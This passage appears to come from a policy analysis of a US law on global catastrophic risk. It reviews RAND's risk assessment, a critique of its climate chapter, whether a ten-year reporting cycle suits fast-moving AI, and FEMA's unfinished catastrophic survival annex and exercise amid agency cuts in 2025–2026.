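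RAND wrote that the Act had "narrowly identified" six threats. The Act gives those six as examples and then asks for a comprehensive list that includes very unlikely threats. RAND acknowledged that other threats could emerge at any time and recommended watching for them. It did not separately assess even the solar storm it used to explain its method.

Leaving out proposals for legislation is easier to justify, since the Act requires them only "as appropriate". The summary makes five recommendations to the United States and other countries: use comprehensive risk assessments, fund a coordinated research program, write plans where the evidence is good enough, expand international cooperation, and adapt planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove. These are reasonable but general, and none specifies an agency, a sum of money or a date.

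The omissions do not prove that DHS failed to comply, because the legal duty belongs to the Secretary, not RAND. According to the report, its analyses would help inform FEMA's response to the Act, and its results did not necessarily reflect DHS's official views. The preface does not mention a submission to the four committees. The Secretary could have sent them this report, a different one, or both, and the published report does not show which, or when.

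RAND was still working on the report after the deadline, since one passage describes rockets under development in "early 2024". In an October 31 announcement in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), RAND called the report new. DHS may have seen drafts earlier.

It is also unclear how much the 16 groups of officials took part. The acknowledgments name staff from DHS, FEMA and the Department of Health and Human Services, but nobody from NASA, the Pentagon or the Department of Energy. This is weak evidence that those agencies weren't involved, since the acknowledgments also mention many unnamed people and DHS could have consulted the agencies itself.

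### Pielke's reading of the climate chapter

Pielke wrote about the report two weeks after it came out and treated it as a DHS publication, despite RAND's disclaimer. He called it "well done" and focused on climate change, stressing that the report did not identify it as an existential risk. In his summary, the risks from climate change are "local and regional, not global".

On climate change, the RAND report noted that current emissions point to warming of 2 to 3°C by 2100. RAND doubted that even 4 to 5°C would clearly be a global catastrophe, which it defined, following earlier research, as the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people. It found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many people in a single event, and judged that even the deaths accumulated over a century would fall short.

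RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* does not rule out a global catastrophe from climate change, so calling the risk "not global" goes too far. It says that any one effect of climate change might be devastating only locally or regionally, but that many disasters together could amount to a global catastrophe, either directly or by straining the Earth's systems until a small shock triggers one. It also considers catastrophic outcomes possible above 4°C of warming.

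The conclusion also depends heavily on the threshold. Elsewhere, the report discusses a much lower one, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. It cites a projection that climate change will cause 529,000 deaths a year by 2050, and at that rate the total would pass 10 million in about 19 years. The lower threshold seems to be meant for sudden events, but the report counts slow harm. A reader could accept all of the report's climate data and still disagree with Pielke about whether the danger is global.

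### Whether ten years is too long

A ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes well because the hazard will hardly change between reports, and a decade gives geologists time to improve their estimates. It also suits large asteroids, since astronomers can usually expect decades of warning.

The assessment is poorly suited to a technology that changes as quickly as AI. RAND's pandemic chapter relied partly on a 2023 study in which language models gave mistaken advice about choosing, obtaining and developing a biological weapon. That finding describes the models of 2023 and was already becoming outdated when the report came out. According to its contents page, the report also spends less than a page on how quickly AI will improve.

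Expert opinion has also been changing. RAND's 2024 assessment quoted critics who worried that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would distract governments from the harm AI already does. By September 2026, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* was featuring a paper on American strategy for superintelligence, with the comment that "a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible". A change in opinion does not show how close such a system is, but RAND went from quoting doubts about the subject to publishing strategy for it in less than two years, and the next required report is not due until the end of 2033.

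The Act sets only a minimum reporting frequency, so the Secretary could report on AI sooner. Section 7303, which requires the assessment, has no timetable. But an extra report on AI would be voluntary, and the Secretary's new authority covers only required reports, so other departments could argue that the Act does not oblige them to help.

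## The plan for civilian survival and the exercise to test it

Sections 7305 to 7308 of the Act require a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe, an exercise to test it, and a report to Congress. The Act sets no deadline for the strategy, and no public record of it had appeared by late 2026.

### What the annex must contain

FEMA lists four Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which coordinate agencies' disaster work: Prevention, Protection, Mitigation, and Response and Recovery. FEMA does not publish the Prevention plan, which concerns terrorist attacks, because it contains sensitive information.

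The Act calls for an annex to each plan, though a survival strategy fits most naturally in the annex to the response and recovery plan. FEMA published that plan, the *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), in March 2023, three months after the Act became law. It covers any incident that needs more than one federal agency and leaves the details of particular dangers to separate annexes. It names five, on food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical incidents. It does not name the annex the Act calls for, though three months may have been too little time to write it.

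The Act calls the new document an "enhanced catastrophic incident annex". FEMA's earlier *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) covered disasters in which state and local officials could not at first set up a command structure. Under it, DHS and FEMA would coordinate the response until those officials could take over, and might send a place fewer supplies if other places needed them too.

The U.S. Code requires the new strategy to provide for civilians' basic needs, including food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation, health services and public safety. The strategy must coordinate relief with states, localities, tribes, companies and charities, and develop partnerships with allied countries that could send goods and services. It must also promote "personal and local readiness and non-reliance on government relief", both after a catastrophe and in tense periods beforehand. Finally, it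 must identify the legal powers the government would use and explain how the strategy would work if infrastructure stayed down for a long time.

Both Senate versions of S. 4488 would have let the President build the strategy from existing contingency plans, as long as he amended them to meet the new requirements. The Act has no such clause but does not forbid the practice. The power outage annex would be a sensible place to start.

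### The assumptions

Planners must assume that the disaster has already overwhelmed most of the usual sources of help. The table compares the Act's five assumptions with the closest ones in FEMA's 2023 response and recovery plan.

| The Act | FEMA's response and recovery plan |
|---|---|
| Several levels of critical infrastructure are offline or destroyed | The incident has cascading effects, for example on infrastructure |
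| Transportation, communications, energy, health care and water may all be affected | Essential services stabilize at different times |
| State, local, tribal and territorial governments are "equally affected or made largely inoperable" | These governments' capacity to help one another runs out |
| The emergency exceeds what state, local and tribal governments can handle under disaster law | The incident requires federal involvement |
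| The military is fighting a war, or for some other reason cannot help much | Coordination with the armed forces "will be necessary" |

The last row shows the clearest conflict. FEMA's plan relies on the armed forces, which can supply aircraft, engineers and field hospitals after a large disaster, whereas the annex must plan for a response mostly without them. The annex would therefore contradict the plan it belongs to, and it would need to specify when each applies.

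The assumption that state governments are "equally affected or made largely inoperable" is also a large departure from normal practice. FEMA's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) treats evacuation as a state and local responsibility, with FEMA working out what help a state or tribe needs on request. In the situation the Act describes, there might be nobody able to make the request. But the Act's wording is loose, and planners who wanted an easier task could assume that state governments were damaged but still working.

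These assumptions are severe but useful, because a strategy that works without the military or the states should also work in a milder disaster, when both can help. But planners who rule out so much help may end up mostly telling people to look after themselves.

### A power failure during a war

Suppose an enemy disables the electricity grid across most of the United States during a war, and damage to large transformers keeps it down for five months. This would easily qualify as a catastrophic incident under the Act, and it could make all five assumptions true at once.

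Water would be among the most urgent basic needs. Treatment plants and pumps need electricity, their backup generators need diesel, and fuel depots need electricity to load the trucks that deliver the diesel. Planners writing the strategy would have to rank the users of fuel, including waterworks, hospitals, food warehouses and police, and decide who would enforce the ranking with few soldiers available. They would also have to decide when to bring supplies to people and when to move people toward supplies, which is harder when most other cities have also lost power.

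The Act lists the state National Guards among the government's partners. Governors normally command the Guard, but the strategy must assume that state governments barely function, and the President may have sent many Guard units to the war. One solution would be to give counties, utilities and charities advance instructions they could follow without hearing from Washington. Private companies own much of the grid, so the strategy would also need an agreed way to decide which city gets the first spare transformer.

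A governor usually has to ask the President for a major disaster declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. If a governor could not ask, the federal government would need another legal basis for acting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security may assign FEMA to coordinate the response to incidents outside that law. That assignment would not authorize anyone to take a company's fuel, so the annex would have to name other statutes for that.

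The Act requires alerts to the public when the threat is elevated, information campaigns, and efforts to increase domestic supplies of necessities. Supplies should increase before the public is told to store food and water, because the warning could otherwise empty the shops. After the power failed, many people could hear official advice only on a battery radio. According to FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024), 51 percent of adults in 2023 believed they were prepared for a disaster, up from 42 percent in 2017, but few of them were probably thinking of five months without power. Household stores would give relief efforts more time and leave more aid for people who had none, but they could not replace a relief system for that long.

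Allies could send transformers, fuel, food and medical teams. But some might be fighting in the same war, and Canada, whose grid connects to the American one, might have lost power too. Manufacturers can take more than a year to build a large transformer, so an agreement to share spares would be much more useful if countries made it before the war.

### A chain of deadlines with no start

The Act requires FEMA to lead the exercise within a year of "the addition of the annex" and the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Neither deadline is set until FEMA and DHS add the annex. If they added it on March 1, 2027, the exercise would be due by March 1, 2028, and the report by March 1, 2029 at the latest.

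The August substitute removed the June 2022 bill's one-year deadline for the strategy. The next table shows what the June bill's deadlines would have been if it had become law on the same day as the Act.

| Step | June 2022 bill | Act | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | December 23, 2023 | No date | No trace of the annex |
| Implementation plan | March 22, 2024 | Not required | Not applicable |
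| Exercise | March 22, 2025 | Within a year of the annex | No national exercise described as testing the annex |
| Recommendations to Congress | No date | No date | No trace |
| Final report | March 22, 2026 | Within a year of the exercise | No trace |

The whole sequence would have ended by the spring of 2026. Under the Act, DHS and FEMA could still be working on the annex without having missed any fixed deadline. They must produce it, though, because the Act says the Secretary "shall" add one to each plan. A court can order an agency to do something it has unreasonably delayed, but whoever sued would first have to show that the delay had harmed them, so it would be easier for Congress to set a date.

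The wording also leaves unclear when the first year starts. The Act requires an annex to each of several plans, but the exercise deadline refers to "the annex". The year might start when the first plan gets its annex or only when the last one does. It makes more sense to count from the annex to the response and recovery plan, because an exercise would mostly test that plan.

Officials have little reason to hurry. *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, the OECD's study of how the United States handles new kinds of risk, cites an official who said that leaders may be reluctant to take on responsibilities without matching resources, because they could be blamed for failing. The annex is such a responsibility, since the Act authorized no money for it. The recommendations to Congress could help, because they must cover preparedness gaps and any extra powers that agencies need. The Secretary could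 send them before the exercise or save them for the final report.

### The public record on the annex and exercise

The annex may exist even though there is no public trace of it. The Act dropped the earlier bills' provision for public release, and FEMA already keeps the Prevention plan private. FEMA has also continued to add to its plans, including an evacuation annex in 2025.

In interviews with the OECD in September and October 2024, DHS officials described plans that assume a condition, such as a major power outage, without specifying its cause. The Act's assumptions call for much the same approach. One official also said that senior leaders had recently tested "a newly developed doctrine and Plan" but did not name it. It could have been an early version of the annex, but the OECD's account does not connect it to the Act.

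The response and recovery plan is due for review every four years, next around March 2027. FEMA says updates will take account of changes in the law, so that review would be a natural time to add the annex.

FEMA already runs a National Level Exercise every two years, with thousands of participants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), the 2022 scenario was an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, and the 2024 scenario was a hurricane in Hawaii combined with cyberattacks in Guam. The 2026 exercise, which began in April and ends in 2027, concerns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure facilitated by a transnational terrorist organization. Its participants include Colorado and the trade association for investor-owned electric utilities.

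This exercise is the closest of the three to the wartime power failure, and FEMA might learn a good deal about such a failure from it. But nothing in the Congressional Research Service's description suggests that the players must manage without state governments or the military, and Colorado is taking part as a working partner. To properly test the Act's strategy, an exercise would need to remove both state and military help for at least part of its duration.

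Since 2006, federal law has required FEMA to test the country's readiness for catastrophic incidents at least every two years, so the Act's exercise adds little by itself. The Act mainly adds a particular strategy to test and a report to Congress on how the test went. The report matters because the government does not publish the results of its National Level Exercises. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had no formal way to track the lessons of its exercises. DHS has since set up a system to track them.

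### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

FEMA, which has to lead the exercise and help write the annex, faced an uncertain future for much of 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, President Trump created a council to review the agency. At about the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service, he dismissed every member of the National Advisory Council, which Congress had set up to advise FEMA's Administrator on emergency management.

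An executive order in March 2025 called for a National Resilience Strategy and moved more responsibility for disasters to the states. The order's text, as quoted by the news site MeriTalk, describes preparedness as best "owned and managed at the State, local, and even individual levels". This agrees with the Act's aim of making people less reliant on government relief, but it fits the Act's assumptions much less well, because the annex is for disasters in which state governments have largely failed. The order could still help by making state governments harder to disable, but only if they get the money and staff to become stronger.

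The Trump administration also closed the US Agency for International Development in 2025 and moved its remaining programs to the State Department. The Act lists the agency's Administrator among the officials the Secretary must work with on the annex. The Secretary of State is on the same list and could take over that role, but the closure broke up an organization whose long experience of moving relief supplies across borders would have been useful in planning for help from allies.

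The review council approved its recommendations on May 7, 2026. They would raise the threshold for federal involvement in disaster recovery and leave more to the states, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reported that the changes would take two to three years and that at least half need action by Congress. With fewer small disasters to handle, FEMA could spend more time on catastrophes, provided it kept the people who know how to plan for them.

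FEMA and the GAO described FEMA's staffing differently. In June, FEMA (2026) reported that fewer than 3,700 incident management staff were deployed to disasters, down from over 6,100 a year earlier, and that the number available to deploy was the second highest in five years. Newhouse (2026), in *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*, reported that the GAO found in August that FEMA had cut staff without considering the effect on future disasters and had no strategic plan for its workforce. The GAO also warned of "critically low staffing", according to Frank (2026), in *GAO: FEMA faces 'critically low staffing' after Trump cuts*. Both accounts could be accurate, since a quiet season leaves more responders available even if the agency is too small for a bad season. Neither account shows how many planners FEMA has for work like the annex.

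The pressure to shrink FEMA had eased somewhat by September. David Richardson, who had tried to eliminate the agency while leading it in 2025, told Hersher (2026) in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* that the administration had abandoned that goal. Later that month, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful* (Williams, 2026) reported that a federal judge had found the plan to halve the workforce violated protections Congress had given the agency.

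The argument over FEMA's size continued anyway. Richardson's November opinion article, *Last Chance*, described a leaked FEMA memo that called for winding down routine disaster assistance within six months. Richardson liked the idea but expected it to fail, partly because he thought officials were too afraid of bad publicity to cut staff. He estimated that FEMA's headquarters had about 6,000 people and thought 1,000 could do everything the law requires. A headquarters that small would have far fewer people to spare for a strategy with no deadline.
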